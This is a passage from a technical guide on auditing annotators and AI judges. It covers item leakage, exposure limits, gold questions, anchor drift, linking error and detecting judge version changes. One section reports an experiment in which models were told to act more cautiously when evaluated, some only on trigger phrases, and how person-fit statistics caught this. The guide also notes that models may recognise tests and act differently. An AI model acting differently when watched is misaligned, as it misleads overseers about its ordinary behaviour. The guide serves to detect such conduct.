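Auditors have to reuse items to compare one audit with the next, and each reuse gives respondents another chance to learn them. Suppose a bank holds 300 items and each batch of work contains three, drawn at random but never repeated for the same reviewer. After 20 batches, a reviewer has seen 60 items, a fifth of the bank. Two reviewers at that point have seen an average of 12 items in common (60 × 60 / 300). Five who compared notes could put together about 202 of the 300 items, and ten could put together about 268.

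If a fraction k of respondents already knows the answer to an item, and the others succeed with probability P, the success rate is

k + (1 − k)P

The same formula gives one respondent's expected score when k is the share of items whose answers that respondent knows in advance. The error rate falls from 1 − P to (1 − k)(1 − P), so knowing half the answers halves the measured error rate. An annotator who is right 80% of the time would then score 90%, and one who is right 95% of the time would score 97.5%. Leakage therefore raises weak respondents' scores the most, unlike errors in the answer key, which lower strong respondents' scores the most.

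Leakage also makes overseers appear to miss fewer flaws. The overseer in the earlier example caught 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flagged 10% of sound ones. If it knew the answers to a fifth of the calibration items, those rates would appear to be 84% and 8%. The auditor would then estimate that 2.5% of all outputs contained a missed flaw, when the true figure was 2.9%.

Leakage reduces the information an item provides, even when the auditor knows k. In the two-parameter model, the share that remains is (1 − k)P / (k + (1 − k)P). For an item matched to the respondent's ability, this share is 82% if k is 10% and 67% if k is 20%.

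### How examiners limit exposure

The way adaptive exams select items creates an exposure problem, because the most informative items are useful for so many people. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 2,000 people who each took 20 items from a bank of 400. When the computer always chose the most informative item, it used some items far too often and left more than half of the bank unused.

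The standard remedy is the Sympson–Hetter method, which separates selecting an item from giving it. If P(S) is the probability that the computer selects an item, and P(A|S) is the probability that it then gives the item to the respondent, the exposure rate is

P(A) = P(S) × P(A|S)

If the computer would select an item for 60% of respondents and the examiner wants no more than 20% to see it, the probability of administering the item once it is selected, P(A|S), should be one third. During the exam, the computer selects the best available item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below that item's P(A|S), the respondent gets the item. Otherwise, the computer moves on to the next best item and draws again.

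Holding back one item makes the computer select others more often, so examiners find the right probabilities by simulating the exam repeatedly. Han points out that they must repeat this whenever the bank changes, even by a single item. The method limits the use of popular items but, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024), may do little to increase the use of neglected ones.

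Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026), in *S2A3*, describe a newer version for the Duolingo English Test. It draws every item by lot, with a probability proportional to

w × r^β

where r is the information the item is expected to provide, w is a weight that holds back overused items, and β controls how strongly the draw favours informative ones. If β is zero and the weights are equal, every item has the same chance. A very large β brings back the rule of always taking the most informative item. In 100,000 simulated sessions with a target of 1%, the most exposed item reached between 1.09% and 1.24%. The limit is therefore approximate, and an examiner still has to count how often each item appears.

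An item that suits only the strongest respondents can stay within an overall exposure limit even if nearly all of them see it. This is a risk for an auditor who tests several strong AI judges from one developer. Examiners can set a separate limit for each level of ability, but in Han's simulations this sharply increased the standard error for respondents whose ability was more than about 1.5 units from the average. The bank had too few very easy and very hard items to spread the exposure across.

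An auditor who draws items at random doesn't need any of these algorithms, because random draws expose all items about equally. What matters then is the size of the bank. von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, describe how Duolingo monitors its banks, and they define effective bank size as

items in the bank / items used per session

They recommend at least 20 for high-stakes tests, consider anything above 50 robust, and treat a value below 10 as a reason to add items. An exam candidate usually takes one session, but a reviewer may do a batch every day, so annotation projects should base the value on the number of items that one person sees before the bank changes. For example, a bank of 300 with three items per batch has a value of 100 if each batch counts as a session, but only 5 if the 60 items that a reviewer sees in 20 batches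 count as one session.

Uneven use shrinks the bank further. von Davier and colleagues multiply the effective size by a factor between 0 and 1:

exp(H) / n

Here n is the number of items and H is the entropy of their use, a measure of how evenly the test uses them. If the auditor uses half of the items equally often and the rest never, the factor is 0.5. They also cite 20% as a common limit on any one item's exposure rate in high-stakes tests. In the example of 300 items, the average exposure rate reaches that limit once each reviewer has done 20 batches.

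Examiners also replace items before they become unreliable. Some replace the whole bank on a fixed schedule. At Duolingo, a dashboard shows the age, difficulty, exposure and response times of items, and experts decide which to retire. A sudden drop in response time can mean that people are remembering an answer instead of working it out. Fixed retirement dates are simpler for a small audit, but they discard sound items along with leaked ones, and each replacement needs a carefully checked answer key.

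### Watching single items for leaks

In an exam that people can take on any day, early candidates can pass questions to later ones. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, developed a way to spot this from the daily share of wrong answers to an item. They fit the curve

πt = π0(1 − exp(−exp(βt + α)))

where πt is the expected share of wrong answers on day t, π0 is the share before the leak, and α and β set when and how fast it changes. If β is negative, wrong answers become rarer over time. The method flags the item when β is significantly below zero.

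They tested the method on a simulated exam with 400 items and 500 candidates a day, each of whom answered 40 items. In one scenario, 20 candidates each shared ten of the items they had seen, at various times. The fraction of candidates who knew a leaked item then rose as 1 − exp(−λd), where d is the number of days since the leak and λ is the speed at which it spread. The table gives the results within a 30-day window.

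| Speed of leak (λ) | Time until half know the answer | Leaked items caught | Average delay | Share who know the answer by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 days | 68% | 12.4 days | 46% |
| 0.10 | 7 days | 87% | 7.8 days | 54% |
| 0.50 | 1.4 days | 99% | 3.0 days | 78% |
| 1.50 | 0.5 days | 99.7% | 2.6 days | 98% |

The method caught most leaks, but only after about half or more of the candidates knew the answer. Monitoring therefore can't replace exposure limits, but it does help to repair scores afterwards, because the fitted curve also estimates when the leak began. In a second scenario, organised thieves memorised items during the first four days. Liu, Han and Li removed answers to suspect items and got much better ability estimates, but when leaks spread fast, this left as few as 22 of the 40 items to score.

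They then applied the method to about ten days of data from a large operational exam that changed its item pools every ten days. It flagged 32 of 2,905 items (1.1%), and they concluded that the exam was fairly secure. They advise removing flagged items at least temporarily, which has little effect on the pool when there are so few. Some flagged items became easier and then harder again, possibly because groups of candidates with leaked answers timed their tests to fall before the next change of pool.

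Nobody confirmed that any of the 32 flagged items had leaked. At the 5% significance level, a test that behaved as designed would flag about 145 items by chance, so this one was evidently much stricter than intended on such a short series and may have missed real leaks. An older method flagged more than 600 items from the same pool, but it had raised false alarms on over 70% of sound items in the simulations, so most of the 600 were probably sound. The estimated number of leaked items can therefore vary about twentyfold depending on the method.

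Most audits have too little data for this kind of monitoring. In the simulated exam, each item received about 50 answers a day. If 50 annotators each answer six gold questions a day, each item in a 300-item bank gets one answer a day. The auditor can still pool items and check whether accuracy rises on the items in use longest but not on newly added ones.

### Gold questions in annotation work

Annotation platforms limit reuse mostly by restricting how often a contributor sees each test question. Appen shows each one to a contributor only once, which prevents them from reusing a remembered answer but doesn't stop contributors from sharing answers with each other. To address this, Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that hides the answer, so contributors never find out which row was a test, but they also don't see the explanation they could have learned from.

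Two other settings can weaken the protection. A job owner can let contributors continue after they have used up all the test questions, which leaves their later work unchecked. Owners can also reuse test questions in a copy of an old job, but they should then exclude the people who worked on the original, or at least score them separately.

A small project can avoid repeats by producing new gold items as part of its normal work. Khan, in *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, describes such a system at Qure.ai, where three annotators transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 calls includes three that doctors or other trusted staff have already annotated, and an annotator can do at most two batches a day. The gold calls look like all the others, and the bank grows whenever trusted staff annotate another call. At that limit, an annotator would see six gold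 calls a day, so a bank of 300 would last 50 working days. After that, trusted staff would have to add six a day to avoid repeats. Khan gives no measurements of whether annotators recognise the gold calls.

The alternative is to tell workers about the gold questions. A *visible gold* question looks like ordinary work until the worker submits an answer, and then shows the right answer and a score. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers drew boxes around the faces in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces. The researchers measured how much the workers' boxes overlapped the correct ones, counting a missed face as zero.

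| Condition | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7% |
| Visible gold at the start only | 75.5% |
| One visible gold photograph for every four ordinary ones | 75.5% |
| Often at first, then less often | 75.7% |
| Same, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

Changing how workers were paid, splitting the task into smaller pieces and having workers build on each other's boxes all failed to improve quality. Visible gold (known-answer photographs) also helped workers maintain quality over time. It held steady among those who kept seeing gold, but declined among those who saw none or saw it only at the start. Starting with frequent checks and then reducing them used 11 gold photographs per 100 tasks, compared with 20 for regular checks.

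Workers in the baseline condition received no gold questions, so the study didn't compare visible gold with hidden gold. The best version added a running score, bonuses and blocking together, so the gain of about four points can't be credited to any one of them. Some workers also left when they met the checks, and the average may have risen partly because careless workers dropped out.

Making gold questions visible to workers improves their work but makes the questions less reliable as tests. Workers flag repeated questions, as noted earlier, and the researchers cite earlier findings that workers who share information can sometimes identify gold questions in advance. Since one set of items can't both teach people and secretly test them, an auditor should keep two. Workers would get answers and explanations for the teaching set but no feedback on the test set, and only the test set would count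 towards their measured accuracy. The teaching set can be small and its items can repeat.

### How AI models come to know an item

*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* compares AI benchmarks with exam questions that students have seen beforehand, because familiarity makes the results less credible in both cases. A leaked exam question spreads from person to person over days, but when a model learns an item in training, every copy of that model has learned it at once. Later models trained on the same data may learn it too. An auditor should therefore look for jumps in scores between model releases rather than a gradual rise.

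It is hard to prove from a model's answers that it saw an item in training. Of the suspected cases described earlier, the item with a success floor of 0.75 may have had wrong options that weak models could rule out. The reward model that agreed with so many wrong keys may have been tuned on similar material rather than on the items themselves. In both cases the auditor has good reason to replace the items without knowing the cause.

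A model with web access can also look up an answer during the audit. Switching off search, as Teo and colleagues did, prevents this, but the audit then measures a weaker system than the one people use. If search is part of the model's ordinary work, it is better to leave it on and write items whose answers have never been published. The auditor can also log the searches and set aside any item for which the model opened a page containing the answer.

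A separate problem is that a model can recognise a test without knowing any of the answers. If it then works more carefully or cautiously than usual, the audit does not measure its ordinary behaviour. Items with the same format, length and instructions as ordinary work are harder to recognise as tests. This is one advantage of calibration items over public benchmarks, whose wording and layout the model may have seen in training.

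Sending an item to a vendor's interface exposes it to that vendor and to any intermediary the auditor uses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, for example, collected answers from 192 models through a single intermediary, OpenRouter. It used public benchmarks, so there was little left to leak, but a private item bank sent the same way would have passed through many companies' systems.

The risk of sending test items to a vendor depends on what the vendor keeps and whether it may train on it. Answering an item does not by itself change the model, so the main risk is to audits of the vendor's later models. The answer key should never leave the auditor's systems, although a vendor that has the questions could work out many of the answers. An auditor can ask for a contract that forbids storage and training, but usually can't verify compliance. Models whose weights are public can run on the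 auditor's own computers, which keeps the items from the vendor. For other models, the auditor should record which items each vendor has received and keep a reserve that no vendor has seen.

### Signs that a respondent knows the items

The most direct check is to write fresh items that test the same skills at the same difficulty, and to compare the respondent's accuracy on old and new ones. If the fresh items give P and the old ones give k + (1 − k)P, then

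k = (old accuracy − fresh accuracy) / (1 − fresh accuracy)

A respondent who scores 90% on old items and 80% on fresh ones would already know the answers to about half of the old set. But with 100 items of each kind, the standard error of that estimate is about 18 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. Fresh parallel items are therefore good for detecting a serious leak, but they give only a rough estimate of its size.

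The comparison also fails if the fresh items are harder than the old ones. To check, the auditor can give both sets to respondents who can't have seen either, such as new annotators or a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the items. If they also score ten points lower on the fresh set, the gap is due to difficulty.

Items with deliberately wrong keys, which are meant to catch respondents that have learned the key, work best with open-ended questions, where an honest respondent is very unlikely to give the same odd wrong answer. With two-choice questions, every honest mistake matches the wrong key. An honest respondent who errs 10% of the time would match the wrong key on four or more of ten such items about 1% of the time, so the auditor needs several matches before suspecting anything. These traps miss a respondent who has seen the questions but not the key and has worked out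 the right answers. The auditor must also leave these items out of the score and shouldn't use them as visible gold, since they would teach people the wrong answers.

Person-fit statistics look for improbable patterns within one respondent's answers. They use the item response model to work out how likely each answer is for someone of the respondent's estimated ability. The common statistic lz starts from the log-likelihood of all the answers:

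L = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then subtracts the value expected for that ability and divides by the standard deviation:

lz = (L − expected L) / SD(L)

Suppose a respondent should have a 90% chance of passing each of ten easy items and a 10% chance of passing each of ten hard ones. A respondent who passes nine easy items and one hard one has an lz of 0. One who passes six easy items and four hard ones has the same total score but an lz of about −4.5. The second respondent may have known some of the hard answers in advance, or may have failed some easy items on purpose.

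*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether lz could detect AI models that change their behaviour in a test. The researchers used 196 items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, this instruction applied to every item, only to the category of harm that the model handled worst, or only to items with a trigger phrase. The researchers worded the instruction as a plain order, as a role to play, or with an incentive.

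They flagged any run whose lz was −0.87 or lower. That cut-off flagged 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction, so the false-alarm rate was 10%. The test used neither labels nor earlier results from the suspect model. The table gives the number of runs flagged.

| Instruction covered | Plain order | Role | Incentive | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
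| Items with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 97% |
| Every item | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% |

The statistic caught at least 80% of selective changes with every wording but missed most of the uniform ones, because a model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. To catch these, the researchers compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with its earlier record. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and together with the statistic it flagged 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. An auditor who uses both should expect a false-alarm rate of at least 10%, since either one can raise a flag.

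These results come from few runs, and even ten detections out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The instruction made models appear safer, not less capable, so it is uncertain how well the method would catch a model that hides its abilities. The models also changed their behaviour because the researchers told them to. A model trained to evade such tests could be harder to catch, and the experiment doesn't measure how often models recognise a test without being told.

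Flags will often be wrong if selective behaviour is rare. If 5% of respondents behave selectively, and the method catches 90% of them but also flags about 10% of the others, about two thirds of all flags will be false alarms. A flag therefore justifies testing again with fresh items, but not rejecting the respondent.

The experiment also didn't test for leaked answers. Person-fit statistics should flag a respondent who knows the answers to a few hard items, but one who knows the answers to the whole bank gets a perfect score, which fits the model of a very able respondent. Liu, Han and Li raise a related problem: methods for detecting prior knowledge in exam candidates depend on an estimate of the candidate's ability, and severe leakage makes that estimate too high. These methods are most useful when leakage is limited, while fresh items also work when it is extensive.

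### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping items secret protects them from leakage but also makes the auditor's mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found most of the wrong keys described earlier because the benchmarks were public. Public items have also let outsiders test new methods. The person-fit audit in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* needs only published item parameters and access to the model, so outsiders could not repeat it if the item bank were secret.

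Respondents can also help find errors in the key. Appen lets contributors contest a test question and shows the job owner how often they do so. If the owner corrects or disables the question, the platform updates the affected scores and readmits contributors who failed because of it. People can't contest a question if they don't know it was a test, so hiding the answers makes a wrong key more likely to go uncorrected. Someone other than the person who wrote the key should review hidden items that good annotators often miss.

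A reasonable compromise is to keep current items secret and publish some later, along with their keys and respondents' answers. The published items should be a random sample of the bank, because items retired for being faulty or leaked would misrepresent the rest. Publishing 32 items, enough for outside experts to repeat the key check described earlier, would use up about a tenth of a bank of 300.

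Outsiders also need to know that the auditor didn't alter the keys after seeing the results. Before the audit, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of each item and its key, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Adding a long random string to each text before computing the hash stops others from guessing the contents. When the auditor later releases an item with its key and random string, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. For items still in use, a second auditor under a confidentiality agreement can solve a random sample without seeing the keys. This exposes the items to a few more people, but of these measures, only this one can find a wrong key before the audit relies on it.

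## Repeated measurements of drift in items, answer keys and AI judges

Suppose an annotation team gets 90% of an auditor's anchor items right in January and 84% of the same items right in June. The team may have become less careful, the items may have become harder, or some of the recorded answers may have gone out of date. If an AI judge scores the team's written answers, the judge may have become stricter. Any of these changes could cause the six-point drop, and each calls for a different response.

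| What changed | What the auditor would see | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | Results move by a similar amount on most items | Give the items to a respondent that has not changed |
| An item | One item moves differently from the others | Compare its shift with those of the other anchors |
| An answer key | Good respondents agree with each other on a different answer | Solve the item again |
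| The AI judge that does the scoring | The same saved answer gets a different score | Have the judge rescore old answers |

Auditors can rescore old answers only if they have kept them, so it helps to store every response with its date, the instructions and the exact version of any model involved. Even a model with fixed weights can give different outputs after its host changes hardware. In *DriftBench*, Vitale collected 236,985 prompts and responses across 105 combinations of model, hardware, numerical precision and serving software, and found systematic shifts when the hardware or precision changed.

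### Five anchors, one of which moved

Because the ability scale has no natural zero, an auditor can't use an item response model to detect whether all the items have drifted together. If everyone's ability rises by half a unit, the answers look the same as if every item had become half a unit easier. An auditor can detect drift in one item only by assuming that others haven't drifted. Habba and colleagues make this assumption for every anchor when they hold old item parameters fixed.

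In the following example, the auditor fits the model to a new group of respondents and sets the scale's zero at the group's average ability, as last year's auditor did.

| Anchor | Difficulty last year | Difficulty in the new fit | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −1.7 |

The simplest explanation is that the new respondents are half a unit better on average, which makes every stable item look half a unit easier. The fifth anchor must also have become 1.2 units easier for a separate reason, such as a leak. If the auditor keeps it in the link, the average shift is −0.74, which overstates the respondents' gain by 0.24. The mean-sigma method gives a larger error because the fifth anchor also narrows the spread of the new difficulties. It would put the average new respondent 1.05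 units above last year's average.

The answers are equally consistent with the respondents having gained 1.7 units while the fifth anchor stayed the same and the other four each became 1.2 units harder. Auditors usually reject this kind of explanation because it is more plausible that one item drifted than that four drifted by the same amount. That reasoning fails when a single cause affects most of the anchors. If four of the five anchors test arithmetic and the new respondents have calculators, those four will move together and the only stable anchor will seem to have drifted.

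### Whether to drop an anchor

The easiest way to find drifting anchors is to flag those whose shift differs from the median shift by more than a set amount, often 0.3 or 0.5 units. In the example, the median is −0.5, and the fifth anchor's shift differs from it by 1.2. The median is safer than the mean because one extreme anchor barely affects it.

A fixed limit ignores how uncertain the difficulties are. The auditor can allow for this by calculating

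z = (shift − median shift) / √(SE²old + SE²new)

and flagging anchors with a z beyond about ±2. With 30 well-matched respondents in each year, an item has to drift by about one unit before the test has an even chance of flagging it. With 500 respondents, about a quarter of a unit is enough. Another common test fits the item twice, once with the same parameters in both years and once with separate ones, and checks whether the separate parameters fit the answers significantly better. Either test will wrongly flag two or three of 50 stable anchors at the 5% level.

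When several anchors have drifted, they distort the scale against which the auditor judges the rest. The usual remedy is purification, in which the auditor removes the worst anchors, re-estimates the link from the rest, and retests every item. Zheng and Yang ran three such rounds in their study of model families.

Keeping a drifted anchor biases the comparison, as the example shows, but dropping anchors is risky too. The smaller set gives a less precise link and may no longer cover the same skills. Worse, the auditor may discard evidence of a real improvement. Suppose a new AI judge is much better at law and only slightly better at everything else. The legal anchors will all seem to have become easier, and an auditor who drops them will report only the slight improvement. So before removing an anchor, someone should look for a cause outside the scores, such as a leak or a change in the facts.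 It also helps to settle the rule for dropping anchors before seeing the results and to report the comparison both with and without the dropped ones.

A middle course is to keep the item in the test but give it new parameters. The item then still helps to measure respondents but no longer affects the link. The OECD's PISA test does this for particular countries and languages. In 115 of the 125 country-language groups in the 2022 round, more than 85% of items still had the same parameters as elsewhere, according to the OECD.

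### Linking error

Even without an obvious outlier, anchors rarely all shift by the same amount. A different choice of anchors would therefore have given a slightly different link. This uncertainty is called linking error, and its simplest estimate is

linking error = SD of the anchors' shifts / √(number of anchors)

For the five anchors above, the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.54 and the linking error is 0.24. Adding anchors reduces this error, but testing more people or models doesn't. If the standard deviation is 0.3 units, ten anchors give a linking error of 0.09. The international tests TIMSS and PIRLS therefore carry over more than 60% of their items from one cycle to the next, according to *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS*. TIMSS had 126 eighth-grade mathematics items in common between 2007 and 2011, which would reduce the error in this example to 0.03.

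PISA includes linking error in the uncertainty of its trends, as *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) describes, and the OECD uses it when testing whether a trend is significant. Linking error can also change an audit's conclusion. If a new judge appears 0.25 units better than the old one, and the sampling error of that difference is 0.10, the gain is 2.5 standard errors and looks convincing. Adding the linking error from ten anchors raises the standard error to 0.14, which reduces the gain to 1.8 standard errors.

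The formula treats each anchor as an independent draw. Anchors that share a source document or test the same narrow skill can drift together, and the true error is then larger than the formula's estimate.

### The reading scores of 1986

The best-known false trend in educational testing came from the US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students. Its initial 1986 results showed a large drop in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight rise among 13-year-olds. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. The remaining possible explanation was that NAEP had changed the assessment, but they could not estimate the effect of the changes from the existing data.

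*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts mostly blamed these changes. The 1986 test was given 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had more background questions, which may have hurt weaker students. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high, because stricter graduation rules may have led some weak 17-year-olds to leave school. Jeanne Chall, a Harvard reading researcher on the panel, argued instead that the decline was real and resulted from changes in teaching, such as less phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, thought that curricula don't change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

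NAEP then ran a *bridge study*, a direct way to separate a change in respondents from a change in the test. In 1988 it gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of students (Education Week, 1988). Since the students came from the same population, a consistent difference between the two sets of results had to come from the tests.

*'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that a new analysis of NAEP's reading results found only a slight decline from 1984 to 1986 and a recovery to the 1984 level in 1988. The large drop originally reported had probably appeared because NAEP asked the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) likewise attributes it partly to changes in the order and context of the questions. The analysis concluded: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP still didn't fully understand the 1986 results and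 left them out of its trend report.

NAEP's *Context Effects* concludes that changes in context or time pressure can cause unacceptably large errors when measuring small changes. An auditor should therefore keep an anchor's text, instructions, position and neighbouring items the same. This matters less for an AI judge that gets each item in a fresh conversation, but Choi and colleagues, and Sachdeva and Boudol, found that the wording of the prompt and the order of its questions can still change the scores.

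Bridge studies are much easier to do with AI judges than with students, because an auditor can run the old and new versions of a judge, or of its instructions, on the same work on the same day. The auditor needs access to the old version, which is easy to guarantee only for models whose weights the auditor has stored.

### Keys that go out of date

A key that was right when the auditor wrote it can become wrong later, which lowers the scores of the best-informed respondents most. Suppose the keys to 5 of 100 open-ended items go out of date. A respondent who is right 95% of the time and knows the new answers will now score about 90%, while an equally able one who relies on old information will still score 95%.

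When an item's key is out of date, good respondents often converge on one particular other answer, whereas when an item becomes harder, the wrong answers tend to vary. Repeating the methods described earlier for finding wrong keys should catch this, but a panel of AI models can miss a recent change because the models learned the old answer in training. Setting a review date for each key is more dependable. The auditor can also state the relevant date or version in the question, so that an item about version 2.3 of a software library keeps its answer when version 3 comes out.

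A test's entire subject matter can become outdated. Haertel (2016) notes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that NAEP's mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds in the early 1970s included using a slide rule. NAEP's governing board ended the long-term trend in science after 1999 because the items were seriously out of date and nobody was sure how to write comparable replacements. In 2004, NAEP gave the old reading and mathematics assessments alongside updated versions, which, according to NAEP, replaced items from the late 1960s whose contexts had dated. The results differed by only a few points, so NAEP continued both trends on their existing scales. An auditor who replaces old anchors should likewise run the old and new sets side by side while both are still usable.

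### Stability across generations of AI models

A direct test of item drift in AI evaluation would estimate item difficulties once from older models and once from newer ones, then compare the results, but such evidence is scarce. *RIDE* (2025) reports that the difficulty order of 2,000 items hardly changed when two weaker models were added to the original 35, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.00. This is a weak test of stability because 35 of the 37 models were used in both estimates.

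Translation is a more demanding test because it changes an item's wording but not its intended meaning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that difficulty carried over reliably between translated versions of a benchmark, but discrimination didn't. Even so, between a third and a half of the items shifted significantly in difficulty after adjusting for how hard each language was overall. These are differences between languages rather than drift over time, but they suggest that auditors should treat a translated or substantially reworded anchor as a new item.

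In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of open-source chat models on the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. Of these changes, 47.5% were declines. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

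All the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and four of the five benchmarks were modified versions, so the figures may not apply to larger models or standard tests. Fan and colleagues also kept only total scores, so their data can't show whether the items' relative difficulty stayed the same as the models changed, which an auditor who reuses anchors needs to know.

Totals can also hide large changes in both directions. A judge that goes from 80 to 82 right answers out of 100 may have gained two and lost none, or gained twelve and lost ten. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, about the level of guessing. It also cites later studies that found many cases where a model update turned right answers into wrong ones.

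One answer per version is not enough to tell which items really changed. A judge with a steady 70% chance of passing an item has a 21% chance of passing it on the first try and failing it on the second. *Beyond the Mean* therefore has each version answer every item several times and looks for changes larger than this random variation.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

A company that monitors an AI product often has a strong AI judge score its outputs and raises an alarm if the scores fall. If the judge's vendor updates it, or someone edits its instructions, the scores may fall although the product is the same. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell which of the two has changed:

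1. Set aside a fixed group of anchors with human scores before monitoring begins, and never use them for anything else.
2. Have the judge score them all once, and record the average gap between its scores and the human ones.
3. During monitoring, have the current judge rescore a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every fifth output.
4. After each rescored anchor, test whether the average gap has changed.
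5. If the product's scores trigger an alarm, wait for a set number of further outputs. Blame the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before or during the wait, and otherwise blame the product.

This works because the anchors and their human scores stay fixed even when the product changes, so any change in the gap must come from the judge.

The test has to allow for the fact that the auditor looks at the data again and again. Li's version works like a series of bets that the judge has become harsher. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

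1 + λ(q − g)

Here g is the gap on that anchor and q is the average gap at the start, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and the stake doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%.

With five scoring criteria, Li runs ten series of bets, one for harsher and one for more lenient scoring on each criterion. Monitoring raises an alarm when any stake reaches 100, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts. As a rough estimate of detection speed, suppose a judge's scores fall by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lowers g by 0.076. With λ at 1 and no random variation, the stake would grow by 7.6% per anchor and reach 100 after 63 anchors, or about 315 outputs.

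Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a public set of AI assistant responses with human ratings. Each of the 60 runs had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised average scores slightly on four of the five criteria. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs, typically after about 500 outputs. When comparing the method with others, Li reports a detection rate of 97% rather than 100%, probably because two of the alarms came before the change.

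A shift this small takes a lot of anchor data to detect. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 outputs, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset of summaries, even the larger set-up detected it in only 50 of 60 runs. The method never attributed this change to the product, partly because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

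In a harder test, Li told the original judge to give top marks only for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This stricter prompt lowered the scores, which could trigger a false alarm about the product. The table shows in how many of 120 runs the method correctly attributed the change to the judge.

| Wait before blaming the product | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
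| 50 outputs | 91 | 115 |
| 150 outputs | 102 | 119 |
| 300 outputs | 110 | 120 |

The method did better on summaries because the strict prompt lowered their scores more, so the anchor scores triggered the alarm sooner. Having too few anchors is a bigger problem than a longer wait, which only delays the result. In a test with an artificially harsher judge and a wait of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change in scores to the product in 98 of 120 runs when it had 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 outputs.

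In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. Li counts "judge" as the right answer in those runs too, because a changed judge makes the evidence about the product unreliable. But the company would still have to rescore the outputs with a judge it trusts to find out that its product had become worse. When only the product became worse, the method detected this in 41 of 60 runs on assistant responses, missed it in 17 and attributed the change to the judge in two.

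For comparison, Li ran the usual test, which checks a rolling window of recent anchors at the 5% level every time a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for Li's method. Even 27 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time, and continuous monitoring involves many more tests, although they overlap. A classical method, tuned in advance to limit false alarms, raised them in 8% of runs with no change, but it detected the real version change in only 8% of runs on assistant responses.

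### Three ways a judge can change

Li's method shows that a judge has changed but not what to do about it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happened when a newer version from the same developer replaced each of three open-weight judges. The judges scored 348 research proposals derived from machine learning conference papers, with the same instructions before and after. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

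s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of the proposal on several criteria, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a general leaning towards high or low scores, and g turns the result into a score. A new version can differ in any of the three parts:

- If b changes, every score moves up or down and the order stays the same. This is a change of *origin*, and the auditor can correct it by recalibrating the scores.
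- If w changes, some proposals change places. No formula applied to the old scores can recover the new *order*, so the auditor has to rescore the old work or keep the old judge.
- If g becomes too flat, different proposals get the same score. The judge has lost *resolution*, and the auditor shouldn't use it for this task.

The table shows the results, with shifts in standard deviations. A positive shift means the new version was stricter. The anchors were 48 proposals, half of them chosen or constructed to be clearly sound or clearly flawed.

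| Judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Share of top 30% that changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 | 39% | 26% |
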